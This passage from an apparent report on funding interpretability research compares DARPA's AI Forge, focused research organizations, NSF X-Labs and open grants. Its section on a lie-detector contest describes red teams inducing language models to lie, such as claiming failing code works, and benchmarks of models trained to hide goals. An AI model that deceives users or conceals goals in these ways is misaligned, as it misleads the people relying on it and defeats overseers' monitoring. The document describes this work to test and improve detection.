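But a year is very short for a university. A professor who hires a postdoctoral researcher three months after the award has lost a quarter of the project, and a doctoral student takes about five years to train. Groups that already have the right people are the most likely to succeed, which works against the program's aim of building a lasting research community. The 30-day contracts DARPA asked about would help, but they wouldn't make hiring faster.

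Teams that want to continue without a gap in funding would have to apply well before they finish. The first call had closed by August, and nearly three months later the site still listed no winners. If later cycles take that long, a team will have to apply by about its ninth month, before it has demonstrated anything. By then DARPA will probably have revised its agenda, and the team's subject may have moved within it or been dropped.

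The US military also funds longer university projects. In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, awarded 20 teams an average of $7.5 million each over five years through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). That average of $1.5 million a year matches the largest first-cycle AI Forge award, though AI Forge also pays for computing. MURI's payments depend on satisfactory progress, so the department can stop a project without making every team reapply each year.

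A better arrangement for interpretability might start with one-year awards and extend the best ones to three or four years. The published procedure for AI Forge ends with the demonstration and does not include an extension. The NSF is also funding much larger projects through X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative. Ruiz (2026) discusses the initiative with its leaders in *A New Model for Science Funding*.

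The short awards also make AI Forge less like the agencies that Goldstein and Kearney studied. Program directors at ARPA-E choose projects themselves and can change them along the way. In AI Forge, a council chooses the projects, and 12 months leaves little time for anyone to redirect them. The evidence that a single well-informed director will back controversial ideas therefore applies only weakly to this program. A council of many agencies might prefer safe proposals that all of its members can accept.

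### Whose problems get solved?

DARPA is paying for research that helps the military use AI. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, and all but the NSF and CAISI are military or intelligence bodies. The agenda includes tools that help operators understand a system during a mission. The program's founding hypothesis is that this research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. Someone who wants the research but thinks governments are already adopting AI too quickly could object to that goal.

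The sponsor's motive makes little difference to much of the technical work. A method that correctly predicts when a model will fail is as useful to a hospital as to an air force, and the hospital could use it under the license. DARPA also treats the projects as fundamental research, a US government category for work whose results researchers can normally publish.

The sponsor has more effect on which research gets left out. Sharkey and colleagues want everybody to study a standard small network, but that work serves no obvious mission. Neither does trying to settle what the basic unit of a network is, which may take more than a year and produce no tool to demonstrate. A mission-driven agency can reasonably decline to fund such work, but then somebody else has to.

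AI companies also influence the research. They helped define the problems, and DARPA told universities that company representatives might read their responses to its first request. DARPA has advertised the program to companies as a chance to gain credibility in national security, make use of top university researchers and help design the systems that will verify future AI. Involving companies makes them more likely to adopt the results, but it also weakens the independence that is one of the main reasons for public funding. A company has little reason to suggest a challenge that might disprove its own safety claims. The government could reduce this problem by publishing who sits on the Governing Council and barring companies from decisions about research on their own models.

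The program also leaves out many of the people who could help. Independent nonprofits can't lead a project, though universities may include outside partners if Riverside Research approves. Foreign universities can't lead one either. US national laboratories can't take part at all, which excludes Argonne and its large service for running open-weight models. The citizenship rule is a serious restriction because American universities rely heavily on researchers from abroad in this field. An agency that works on military problems has security reasons for such rules, but they are harder to justify for unclassified work that will be released under an open license.

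Northeastern University, which hosts NDIF, is among the 129 participants and could apply. A one-year award might pay for a new feature on the platform, but it couldn't replace NDIF's NSF grant.

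## When does a focused research organization fit?

A one-year AI Forge award can pay a university team to show that a new interpretability tool works, but it won't pay anyone to repair the tool when the next model has a different design. Academics have little reason to do that for free, since maintaining software leads to few publications. In 2020, Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the focused research organization (FRO) for this kind of work. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) describes an FRO's typical products as tools, datasets and processes that are neither profitable nor publishable.

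A focused research organization (FRO) needs a technical goal specific enough that people can tell whether it has been met. One leader runs its full-time team, and its founders plan from the start what will happen to the work when the money ends. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick give the usual size as 10–30 staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years. Early proposals allowed for larger budgets. A 2022 comment in *Nature*, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, suggested $20–100 million over about five years.

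### How a proposal becomes an organization

Most FROs so far have come through Convergent Research, a nonprofit that Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded in 2021. Convergent Research's *Get involved* explains how to propose one. Suppose an engineer wants to build software for inspecting very large language models. She sends in a proposal of a few pages, and the staff ask outside experts about it. If the idea looks suitable, Convergent searches for a donor, because it doesn't fund FROs itself. The main donor usually has to give at least $10 million. The engineer writes a long technical plan with milestones, which specialists review, only after a donor is interested, so a good idea that appeals to no donor fails before anyone has examined it in detail.

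Convergent also lists the kinds of proposals it tends to reject, including two that people might make for interpretability. One is to hire 20 of the best researchers and let each follow their own ideas in the same building. The other is to attack the biggest problem in a field directly. Convergent would therefore probably reject a proposal to "solve interpretability", though it might accept one to build and maintain a dull but necessary piece of software. It also rejects projects that a university lab could do with more money or a start-up could do with investors' money. It has ruled out three or four ideas because they seemed too risky for society.

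An FRO can end by handing its work to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. Handing it to a company may not suit a funder who wanted a public good. Forest Neurotech, an FRO working on ultrasound brain interfaces, promised in a 2024 press release on Business Wire to share its tools and discoveries with scientists. It later made what another founder calls an "exit" to Merge Labs, a brain-interface company in which OpenAI has invested, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). A company may well get the technology to patients faster. But if an interpretability FRO made a similar exit, one of the AI companies it was supposed to help outsiders examine could end up controlling its tools.

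Convergent promises that academics and nonprofits will keep free use of an FRO's inventions for research. This promise might not cover a regulator inspecting a model or a company checking a competitor's safety claims. A public funder could avoid the problem by requiring an open license in the first contract.

### What the first FROs delivered

By December 2025 Convergent had launched ten FROs. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone lists their main results. They include the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets in the body, and a global atlas of how efficiently the ocean would absorb carbon if people made it more alkaline. One FRO improved the cost-performance of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, 27-fold. Another, E11 Bio, is still trying to make maps of the brain's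 wiring a hundred times cheaper.

Convergent has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors since 2021. That is about $40 million for each of the ten organizations it has launched, although some of the money presumably pays for Convergent's own work and for future organizations.

Marblestone and Gamick report several problems. They had copied their milestones from DARPA, with specific numbers to reach by specific dates, and found that nobody could predict the right numbers years ahead. They now prefer a fixed long-term goal and near-term plans that the team revises several times a year. Some founders struggled to make quick decisions, to release work before it felt perfect, or to manage a growing staff, so Convergent recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Raising money halfway through a project was also hard. Recruitment went better than they had feared, but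 they say FROs have trouble matching big technology companies' salaries for some of the best-paid jobs.

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who invented, run or promote FROs. Nobody has compared FROs with what universities would have done with the same money. Five years is also a short time to judge tools meant for other scientists to build on. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

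alexaraki's *What I did wrong with Artemis*, a rare account from outside Convergent's leadership, describes a planned $35 million FRO to find better animal models than mice. Its founder shut it down in December 2025. Perhaps fewer than ten people in the world could fund it, were giving money away and cared about the science. The founder also found it hard to change direction while asking donors to commit to a detailed plan, and took another month or two to close Artemis after deciding that it wouldn't work. Interpretability has more interested donors than research on unusual laboratory animals does, but a founder in any field could be slow to close a failing project.

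The most useful precedent for interpretability is the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Mathematicians and companies rely on Lean. Lean FRO reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped prove a new result about gaps between primes, also with a Lean version. Leonardo de Moura had described Lean in a 2015 paper, and it already worked when the FRO took it over and gave it a paid staff.

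Lean is also an example of why a fixed lifespan can be hard to keep to, since a programming language's users need someone to maintain it indefinitely. The Lean FRO hopes to become a foundation like those that support Rust and Linux.

### The government version

In May 2026 NSF announced X-Labs, which will spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent research teams. The name comes from a proposal by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* argues that ambitious projects often need full-time teams of engineers and scientists who can change course as results come in.

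A team first gets up to $1.5 million for Phase 0, a preparatory stage of about nine months in which it works out its milestones, its budget and who will govern it. NSF then decides whether to continue. *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts the next stage at $10–50 million a year for two to three years, after which NSF reviews the team again. At $50 million a year for three years, one lab would use $150 million, so the $1.5 billion program could fund only ten. At $10 million a year for two years, it could fund about 75.

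In Ruiz's interview, Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs and earlier helped set up the government AI center now called CAISSI, said he wanted to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". He argues that nobody knows which ways of organizing research will work as AI advances, so the government should try several instead of perfecting one. Phase 0 lets a team show some technical progress before NSF risks much money. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the NSF directorate responsible for the program, says in the same interview that Congress wanted it to experiment with how it funds research as well as what it funds.

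In its solicitation, NSF also tries to free teams from slow institutions, like the university where Lavinda's request for free AI accounts sat in the ticket system for eighteen days. By the second stage, a lab must control its own hiring, spending, inventions and research direction, and should make decisions in "days not weeks". A university can host a team during Phase 0 but can't run it after that. NSF has since softened the test, telling applicants that it is "not a set of bright-line rules". When Rock-Torcivia reported on the program in July, NSF still hadn't written the criteria for choosing which teams continue.

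NSF had announced five topics by November 2026:

- Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging
- Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics
- Super Intelligence for Physical Systems
- From Sequence to Function
- Computation at the Limit of Physics

None of the titles mentions interpretability. The third comes closest, because a lab that builds AI for machines might want to know why its system fails, but understanding networks would be a side task. On December 7, NSF named the first seven teams it intends to fund, all of them working on scientific instruments. One of them, Theia Labs, belongs to Convergent.

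NSF asked the public in September for more topics, so interpretability could still become one. Even then, the rules would be an obstacle. They exclude technologies that already attract substantial money from industry or venture capital, and AI companies and start-ups such as Goodfire invest in interpretability. An interpretability team could reasonably argue that companies pay for tools to study their own models but not for free tools that work on everyone's. The rules also exclude projects whose main purpose is to build a testbed or data center. NSF also asks for more than papers and datasets, and it hopes that the labs' technologies will eventually attract private investors, to whom an interpretability team would have little to offer. In the FAS interview, Rodriques urged NSF to support open-source work that is far from any market, because the private sector is least likely to do it.

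Pierre Azoulay, who recommended the DARPA model for some kinds of research, is skeptical of X-Labs. According to Pacheco-Torgal's (2026) summary of his essay in *Science*, Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and waste scientists' time. But he argues that institutes with guaranteed money can develop rigid hierarchies, while grants pay for graduate education and let scientists move between employers. *Science* also reported that NSF was cutting other research to pay for the program. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) denies this and puts X-Labs at about 2% of NSF's research budget. FAS published the original proposal for FROs, so it isn't neutral, but a program of that size is unlikely to replace university grants.

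Britain has gone further toward applying FROs to AI safety. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited proposals in several areas, including mathematics for safe AI. It received nearly 100 applications and chose five teams for a six-month residency. One team worked on using hardware to govern AI. Bolsamania's *Convergent Research and ARIA Launch Two New UK Focused Research Organizations* names the two FROs that followed: Meridial, which is building a microscope system for tracking connections in living brains, and Echo Labs.

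### What could an interpretability FRO promise?

A funder needs a goal that outsiders can check. Suppose a new FRO promised that, within five years, any researcher could inspect the three most capable open-weight models. It would maintain software for reading and changing their activations, and publish labels for the neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in five layers of each model.

The Lean FRO gives a rough idea of the cost. De Moura reports a gift of $5 million for a three-year project with five engineers, or about $330,000 per engineer per year. At that rate, a staff of 20 would cost about $33 million over five years. If the whole budget were $50 million, $17 million would remain for computing and everything else. DeepSeek R1 represents each token with 7,168 numbers per layer, so storing a billion tokens from five layers at 16 bits per number would take about 72 TB, which a team this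 size could manage.

The milestones might look like this:

| Month | The team delivers | Outsiders check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Software for patching one model with over 600 billion weights | Whether ten other groups can repeat a known experiment with it | Adopt a rival tool and improve that |
| 18 | Labels for neurons and features in five layers | Which labels are more accurate, and how much the autoencoders miss | Drop the worse method |
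| 30 | The same for a second model | Whether the labels help people find flaws planted in the model | Stop labelling and keep only the software |
| 48 | Three models, plus a signed agreement with a permanent host | How many groups use the tools each month | Spend the last year closing down |

To check the labels at month 18, an outside group could draw 1,000 features at random. For each, it would show a judge the label and two passages, only one of which strongly activates the feature, and ask the judge to pick that passage. Guessing would score 50%. If the judge got 80% right, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so the group would not need to check millions of labels by hand. The test should include passages on closely related topics. If a feature for golden retrievers were labeled "dogs", the label would pass easily against a passage about tax law, but a passage about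 poodles could show that it is too broad.

For the autoencoders, researchers often replace a layer's activations with the reconstructed ones and see how much worse the model predicts text. They compute

share recovered = (deleted − rebuilt) / (deleted − original)

The terms are the model's average prediction errors with the layer's activations deleted, rebuilt by the autoencoder, and left unchanged. If the errors are 8.0, 2.3 and 2.0, the share is 5.7 / 6.0, or 95%. Even at 95%, the remaining 0.3 could be the difference between a frontier model and a much weaker one, a problem the GPT-4 autoencoder had. The funder should therefore ask which smaller model has the same error as the model with rebuilt activations, and set the target by that comparison.

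The test at month 30 matters most, because accurate labels might still be useless. One group of investigators would use the labels to look for the planted flaws, and another would look for them in the same time with only the model's replies. If the labels gave no advantage, as in the 2026 experiment with automated investigators, the FRO could keep six people to maintain the software and let the other 14 go. This would save about $12 million in staff costs over the remaining two and a half years, and the negative result would be useful to everyone else planning to train large autoencoders.

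The FRO's leader shouldn't decide whether it has failed, because the founder of Artemis took a long time to accept failure. Convergent already sits on its FROs' boards and can press them to abandon a plan. For a publicly funded FRO, the contract could give that decision to a small panel with no stake in either method.

### Could an existing nonprofit do it?

Several nonprofits already do parts of this work. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to build open language models, and later became a research institute. It trained Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion weights, and released 154 checkpoints for each model along with the training data. Researchers still use these to study how abilities develop during training. Pythia is probably the best evidence that a small nonprofit can produce a resource the whole field wants, though its largest model is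 much smaller than today's best open-weight models.

Transluce launched in 2024 and soon published AI-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. It has since worked on testing models' behavior as well as their internals. Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin started in 2023, is a website where people can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it and try amplifying it. It hosts the autoencoders from Gemma Scope, among others. The imaginary FRO's product would closely resemble Neuronpedia, but with much larger models and stricter tests.

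Unlike FROs, these organizations didn't start with one goal and a closing date, so they can follow the field when it changes. EleutherAI could move from training models to studying them without asking a funder to rewrite its founding plan. But it also means that donors have no agreed point for judging whether the work has succeeded, and that a website thousands of people use can remain dependent on a few people and the next grant.

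By Convergent's rule, a funder should set up an FRO only if no existing organization can do the job. It would therefore make sense to invite these nonprofits to bid before creating a competitor that would try to hire the same engineers. They already have users and working software, which a new organization might need a year or more to acquire. The case for a new FRO would be stronger if none of the nonprofits wanted to grow to 20 engineers for a single task, or if the funder wanted an outside group to test their labels.

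### Would the roadmap go out of date?

Interpretability may be too unsettled for a five-year plan. In 2024 almost anyone writing such a plan would have centered it on sparse autoencoders, which some researchers two years later think are an unnecessary step. Even the Lean FRO, whose field has much firmer foundations, has switched from year-long roadmaps to a six-month one, covering September 2026 to February 2027, because it says the field is "changing too quickly". It has also decided not to build a debugger, which users often ask for, because AI agents are already good at finding bugs.

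An FRO can survive that kind of change if its funder sets the tests in advance and leaves the method open. The month-18 milestone does this by comparing neurons with features and letting the team continue with whichever does better. If somebody invents a third method by then, the team can test that too. Marblestone and Gamick reached a similar compromise after their own trouble with milestones.

A proof in Lean, however, either passes the checker or doesn't, so Lean's developers can change almost everything else and still know whether they have succeeded. Interpretability has no such test, because researchers don't agree on what a correct explanation is. Planted flaws are only a partial substitute, since they may be easier to find than natural ones. The organization also can't switch methods as easily as the plan allows. If it has hired ten specialists in autoencoders, they will be slow to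 conclude that neurons work better, and if they do, it will have to retrain or replace them.

That makes an FRO a poor way to find out what the basic unit of a network is. Several small teams with different ideas could work on that question for less money, and it wouldn't matter much if most of them were wrong. An FRO is better suited to building what researchers will need whatever they decide to measure, such as software that can access the internals of the largest open-weight models, and collections of models with known flaws to practice on. The standard small network that Sharkey and colleagues want is another candidate. Small networks are cheap enough that an FRO could train several and see which ones people choose to study.

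## What do open grants produce?

Open grants are the obvious way to pay several small teams to test rival ideas about the basic unit of a network. A researcher picks a question and sends a funder a proposal and a budget. Outside experts usually score the proposals, and the funder pays for as many of the best as it can afford. The researcher hires staff, chooses models and methods, and can usually drop an approach that isn't working. No official redirects the project halfway through, as a DARPA manager might.

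The funder still influences the research through the topics it invites. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences asked for interpretability methods that detect or reduce deception by language models. It excluded work on better sparse autoencoders unless the team also measured whether they helped with monitoring or changing a model's behavior. A group that simply wanted to know whether neurons or features were the right unit would have had to apply elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was broader. It listed 21 research areas, one of which was finding features by methods other than sparse autoencoders, because so many people were already working on those. (Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving.)

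### What the programs offer

The main programs differ most in whom they accept and how much they require in an application. The NSF row shows the 2023–24 limits for a small project in its core computing programs, which accept proposals on interpretability and most other topics in computer science.

| Program | Award | Length | Who can apply | Computing | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt pilot, 2026 | $300,000–$1 million | 1–3 years | Individuals, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits worldwide | Money or time on the funder's machines | Staff and outside reviewers |
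| Coefficient Giving call, 2025 | Usually $50,000–$5 million | Usually 0.5–2 years for a single project | Individuals, academic labs, existing and new nonprofits | Part of the budget | 300-word summary, then staff investigation |
| UK Alignment Project, 2025 | £50,000–£1 million | Varies | Researchers worldwide, in any discipline | Cloud and model credits | Short application, then expert review |
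| NSF small computing project | Up to $600,000 | Up to 3 years | US universities and nonprofits | Separate application | Outside reviewers, then staff |

The award totals aren't directly comparable, because universities charge funders for overhead such as buildings and administration. Schmidt Sciences caps this charge at 10%. If a university adds 50% to the direct costs of an NSF project, a $600,000 award leaves $400,000 for the research, whereas the same sum from Schmidt would leave about $545,000. Schmidt's grantees also get software engineering help and credits for commercial models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

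The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, philanthropies and companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of all applications. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, says the winners work in eight countries. Funding totaled £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. DIGIT reported that the program could also offer up to £5 million in cloud credits.

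Only part of that money goes to interpretability. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists interpretability among the subjects, but AISI also funds economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. The three projects the article describes are about an AI system that checks its own hypotheses, the economics of incentives, and a more predictable way of training. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so the money isn't purely public.

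Applying takes time that researchers could spend on research. If AISI's first form took five working days and a full proposal took ten more, applicants would have spent about 5,000 days altogether, or 84 per funded project. If all 800 applicants had written full proposals from the start, they would have spent 12,000 days. Open Philanthropy asked for less work at the first step, only 300 words, and aimed to reply within two weeks.

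A funder can also look for projects itself. MATS, a training program for new researchers, says on its page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* that Coefficient Giving's staff suggest neglected topics to researchers who might take them on. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance says the organization is moving staff from that open call to finding projects. With this approach, fewer applications are wasted, but researchers the staff have never heard of are less likely to get money.

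These programs open irregularly, which makes them hard for a university group to plan around. All three special calls in the table had closed by June 2026. AISI had promised another round that summer, but in *The Alignment Project* it now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

*Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes British funding for AI laboratories at two universities. Funding for a named laboratory is closer to block funding, in which an institution chooses how to divide a large sum among its own projects, than to an open grant. It may suit interpretability well if a laboratory wants to keep a team together for years. But the £60 million is for AI research in general, and only the part spent on studying model internals should count as support for interpretability.

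### A blind test for lie detectors

When researchers choose their own methods, their results are often hard to compare. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a lie detector that scored 0.94 on models trained to hide a goal. The best activation probe in *Did you lie?* (2026) had a median score of 0.75 on models from the same collection. Both scores are AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. But one group averaged its results over two base models while the other used one, and their detectors also differed in training data and design, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

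Schmidt Sciences paid for a contest in summer 2026 that put many lie detectors through the same test. Cadenza Labs, which studies lie detection, ran it with NDIF. "Red teams" produced lies and "blue teams" tried to detect them.

Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* explains how to make the test. A red team gets a model to lie, for example by pressuring it in the prompt or giving it extra training, and records its answers. An answer counts as a lie if the model states something it believes to be false, such as telling the user that its code works after seeing the code fail a test. The team establishes what the model believes by asking it repeatedly when it has no reason to lie. The team then labels each answer as honest or a lie and keeps the collection secret until the contest ends.

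Nine red teams supplied data, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). The blue teams submitted their detectors as code, which the organizers ran on the secret data through NDIF, so nobody needed their own GPUs. The organizers ranked the detectors by average AUROC across all the secret datasets, to reward those that worked on several kinds of lie. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, the data was secret because the blue teams have to show that their tools can reveal behavior the teams didn't know about in advance.

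The test was cheap, with payments of at most $293,000, slightly less than Schmidt's smallest research grant. Each of the nine red teams could earn $25,000 plus $2,000 for computing, and the prizes came to $50,000. These figures exclude the organizers' time and the use of NDIF's machines.

EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* (2026) describes the black-box detector built by EleutherAI, one of the leading teams. Detectors in the black-box track could read the conversation, query the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model. EleutherAI's detector first had the trusted model answer the question without seeing the suspect model's reply. The trusted model then broke that reply into separate claims. Finally, it classified the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the two options in opposite orders. The detector scored 0.926 on the practice data.

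In the white-box track, where detectors could also use the suspect's internals, the team reached 0.945. Much of its method didn't involve activations. The detector prompted the suspect model with its own conversation and a question about whether the final reply was accurate and honest, then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It used a probe on activations only for conversations where the model had used tools and made no checkable factual claims. When the team tested five of its probes on other data, each did very well on some kinds of lie and fell below chance on others, scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

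That result is disappointing for interpretability, and another large test, AuditBench, had a similar one. AuditBench consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AuditBench's main finding is that tools without internal access beat tools with it. A funder that supports interpretability for its practical benefits needs to see results like these, but separate projects that each choose their own test may never produce them.

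The secret data also revealed a weakness in a detector that had done well on public data. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used NDIF to build a new lie detector at BRAC University in Bangladesh. On public collections of lies by a Llama model with 70 billion weights, it averaged 0.906, against 0.778 for a standard probe. They then froze their procedure and tested it on eight of the contest's ten secret datasets. The new detector scored 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30, while the standard probe scored 0.784. The contest used different models, which may explain part of the reversal.

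### What a common test can miss

A flaw in a shared test can mislead everyone who uses it. EleutherAI found that a simple baseline, a trusted model that reads the conversation, scored 0.961 on one of the two practice datasets. Most of the lies in that dataset were factual claims that the trusted model could check against information from its training.

Other models can sometimes detect a false "I don't know" from the question alone. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Google's Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same denial to each. Only the questions differed, but three other models still separated the lies from the honest denials with scores of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because models trained on similar text tend to answer the same questions correctly. Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama using activations and scored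 0.793, though directions chosen at random could reach about 0.73. The two tests used different questions and models, so they can't show how much the activations added. Measuring that would require testing both kinds of detector on the same conversations. In its grant call, Schmidt sensibly asks for tools that outperform methods without access to the weights.

Building the test is also somewhat circular. *Did you lie?* points out that a red team has to prove what a model believes before it can label a statement as a lie, and that this proof is itself a kind of lie detection. Red teams may therefore favor lies that existing methods can identify. The most worrying lies, in which the model never reveals its belief in any setting, are the hardest to include.

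AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but a company monitoring millions of conversations has to decide which ones to flag. Al Zami and colleagues set a threshold at which a detector would wrongly flag 1% of honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies on any model. A contest scored only by AUROC gives teams little reason to work on catching more lies at a low false-alarm rate.

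The contest also didn't get the teams to work together. Thirty teams signed up, but only 19 submitted a detector, and only three of those did so in the first week. EleutherAI's researchers felt isolated for most of the month, and learned more from a short talk with a rival team afterwards than from the previous two weeks of work. They suggest two-week rounds, with the winning methods published after each so that other teams can build on them. That would make the contest more collaborative, but the entries would be somewhat less independent of each other.

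Such a contest can make open grants easier to compare without telling researchers which method to use, but it can't decide every question in the field. For example, a detector built from neurons might beat one built from autoencoder features even though neither shows how the model produces a lie.

### Where influential results came from

Open grants have helped pay for well-known results. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and two colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a form of activation patching to find where a model stores facts, such as the city a landmark is in, and then changed individual facts by editing the weights. The paper acknowledges an open grant from Open Philanthropy, along with support from a directed program, DARPA's Explainable AI, and from Israeli research funders. It also drew on unpaid work, because one of the models they studied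 was GPT-J, which EleutherAI had released when it was still a group of volunteers.

Sparse autoencoders have a similarly mixed history. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, appeared in September 2023. The authors collaborated through EleutherAI, which supplied donated computing. Open Philanthropy supported one author, the Long-Term Future Fund (another philanthropic grantmaker) supported a second, and a training program helped a third. A few weeks later Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used much the same method.

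The timing shows why it is hard to credit a grant with a discovery. The field would probably have had sparse autoencoders by the end of 2023 even without those two philanthropic grants. The grants may have done more to widen access to the method, since Cunningham and colleagues applied it to models that anyone could download. Tracing funding back from famous papers also leaves out projects that failed, so it can't show how often grants work or whether another form of funding would have done better.

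AISI rejected 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist. It could follow the funded and rejected teams for three years to see how many of the rejected teams did the work anyway and whether the funded teams achieved much more. The fairest comparison would be between proposals just above and just below the cutoff, because AISI presumably had good reason to rate the top ones higher. The result would be rough with so few projects, but it would be stronger evidence than any list of acknowledgments.

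The two autoencoder papers are also an example of duplication, a common complaint about scattered research. This duplication was probably worth the money, because two groups working on different models found that the method produced features people could name. EleutherAI kept two lines of work separate during the contest so that its researchers wouldn't settle on the same idea too early. Duplication is harder to justify when five teams each spend months building the same software or saving the same activations. Funders could prevent some of this by publishing a short description of every project when they award the grant and asking applicants to check which tools already exist.

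Software also tends to decay after a grant ends. The contest required every team to release its code under an open license, which lets others repair it but doesn't pay anyone to do so. One solution comes from biology, where Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announces $10.1 million over two years for 18 projects that support widely used research software, or about $280,000 per project per year. An interpretability funder could reserve money for similar awards and choose tools by how many other groups depend on them. This would be cheaper than founding a focused research organization for each tool, and it would suit software that already has users and needs only one or two engineers.

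### Would longer grants work better?

Most of the grants in the table last three years or less. The best-known evidence for longer grants comes from biomedical research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American philanthropy, with similar scientists who relied on standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

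The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists instead of funding particular projects. In the period the study covers, appointments lasted five years and were renewable, the first review was fairly lenient, and scientists could change direction whenever they liked. Those who lost their appointments still got some money while they wound down their work. A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a project the scientist has described in advance. Renewal depends heavily on results, so a laboratory can lose its funding after a failed experiment.

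Howard Hughes picks scientists who are already doing well, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would exaggerate the benefit. The economists instead compared 73 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely Howard Hughes was to appoint that person. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

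The appointees published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. If a scientist on standard grants would have written 50 papers, two of them in the top 1%, the estimates imply about 70 papers and four in the top 1% with Howard Hughes funding. The appointees also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper, after adjusting for the papers' age. This makes it more likely that they were taking greater risks, since better scientists with unchanged habits should have had fewer of these papers.

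However, the groups differed in more than how long and forgiving their funding was. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and its reviewers may have noticed promise that didn't show up in publication records. Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, particularly in interpretability, where well-known explanations have turned out to be incomplete.

The finding is most relevant to researchers with a track record that funders can judge. An experienced researcher who wants to rethink what a feature is could use five years of secure funding, and might spend the first two on ideas that fail. Someone new to the field may need only $50,000 and six months to show that an idea is worth pursuing. Schmidt's program, like Howard Hughes, doesn't treat its meetings with grantees as evaluations, so researchers can admit that something isn't working. But its projects end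 after three years at most, and a researcher who needs another grant by then has good reason to choose a question that will lead to a paper within two years.

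## What do other sciences show about large and small research efforts?

The Howard Hughes study compared ways of supporting individual scientists. Other researchers have asked whether large and small teams do different kinds of work, and whether a budget produces more research when it is divided into a few large grants or many small ones. Three well-documented projects in biology centralized research to different degrees and had very different results.

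### Are small teams more original?

The best-known evidence in favor of small teams comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and the version that *Nature* published in 2019 covered about 65 million. They wanted to know whether a new work displaced the ideas it built on or developed them further, and judged this by what later authors cited:

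disruption = (new only − both) / (new only + both + old only)

Suppose a paper introduces a new way to read activations and cites one older paper. Of five later papers, three cite only the new paper, one cites both, and one cites only the older paper. The score is (3 − 1) / 5, or 0.4. Scores run from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites only the new one.

By this measure, large teams mostly developed existing ideas. As teams grew from one person to 50, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Large and small teams choose different subjects, which explains part of the gap in disruption. But nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same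 scientist and adjusted for the topic.

Two of their less famous results matter more for interpretability. The pattern was inconsistent in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that the database left out. Also, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may have preferred safe proposals, or the teams may have felt bound to the plans they had submitted. Either way, a funder can't assume that standard grants to small groups will produce unusually original work.

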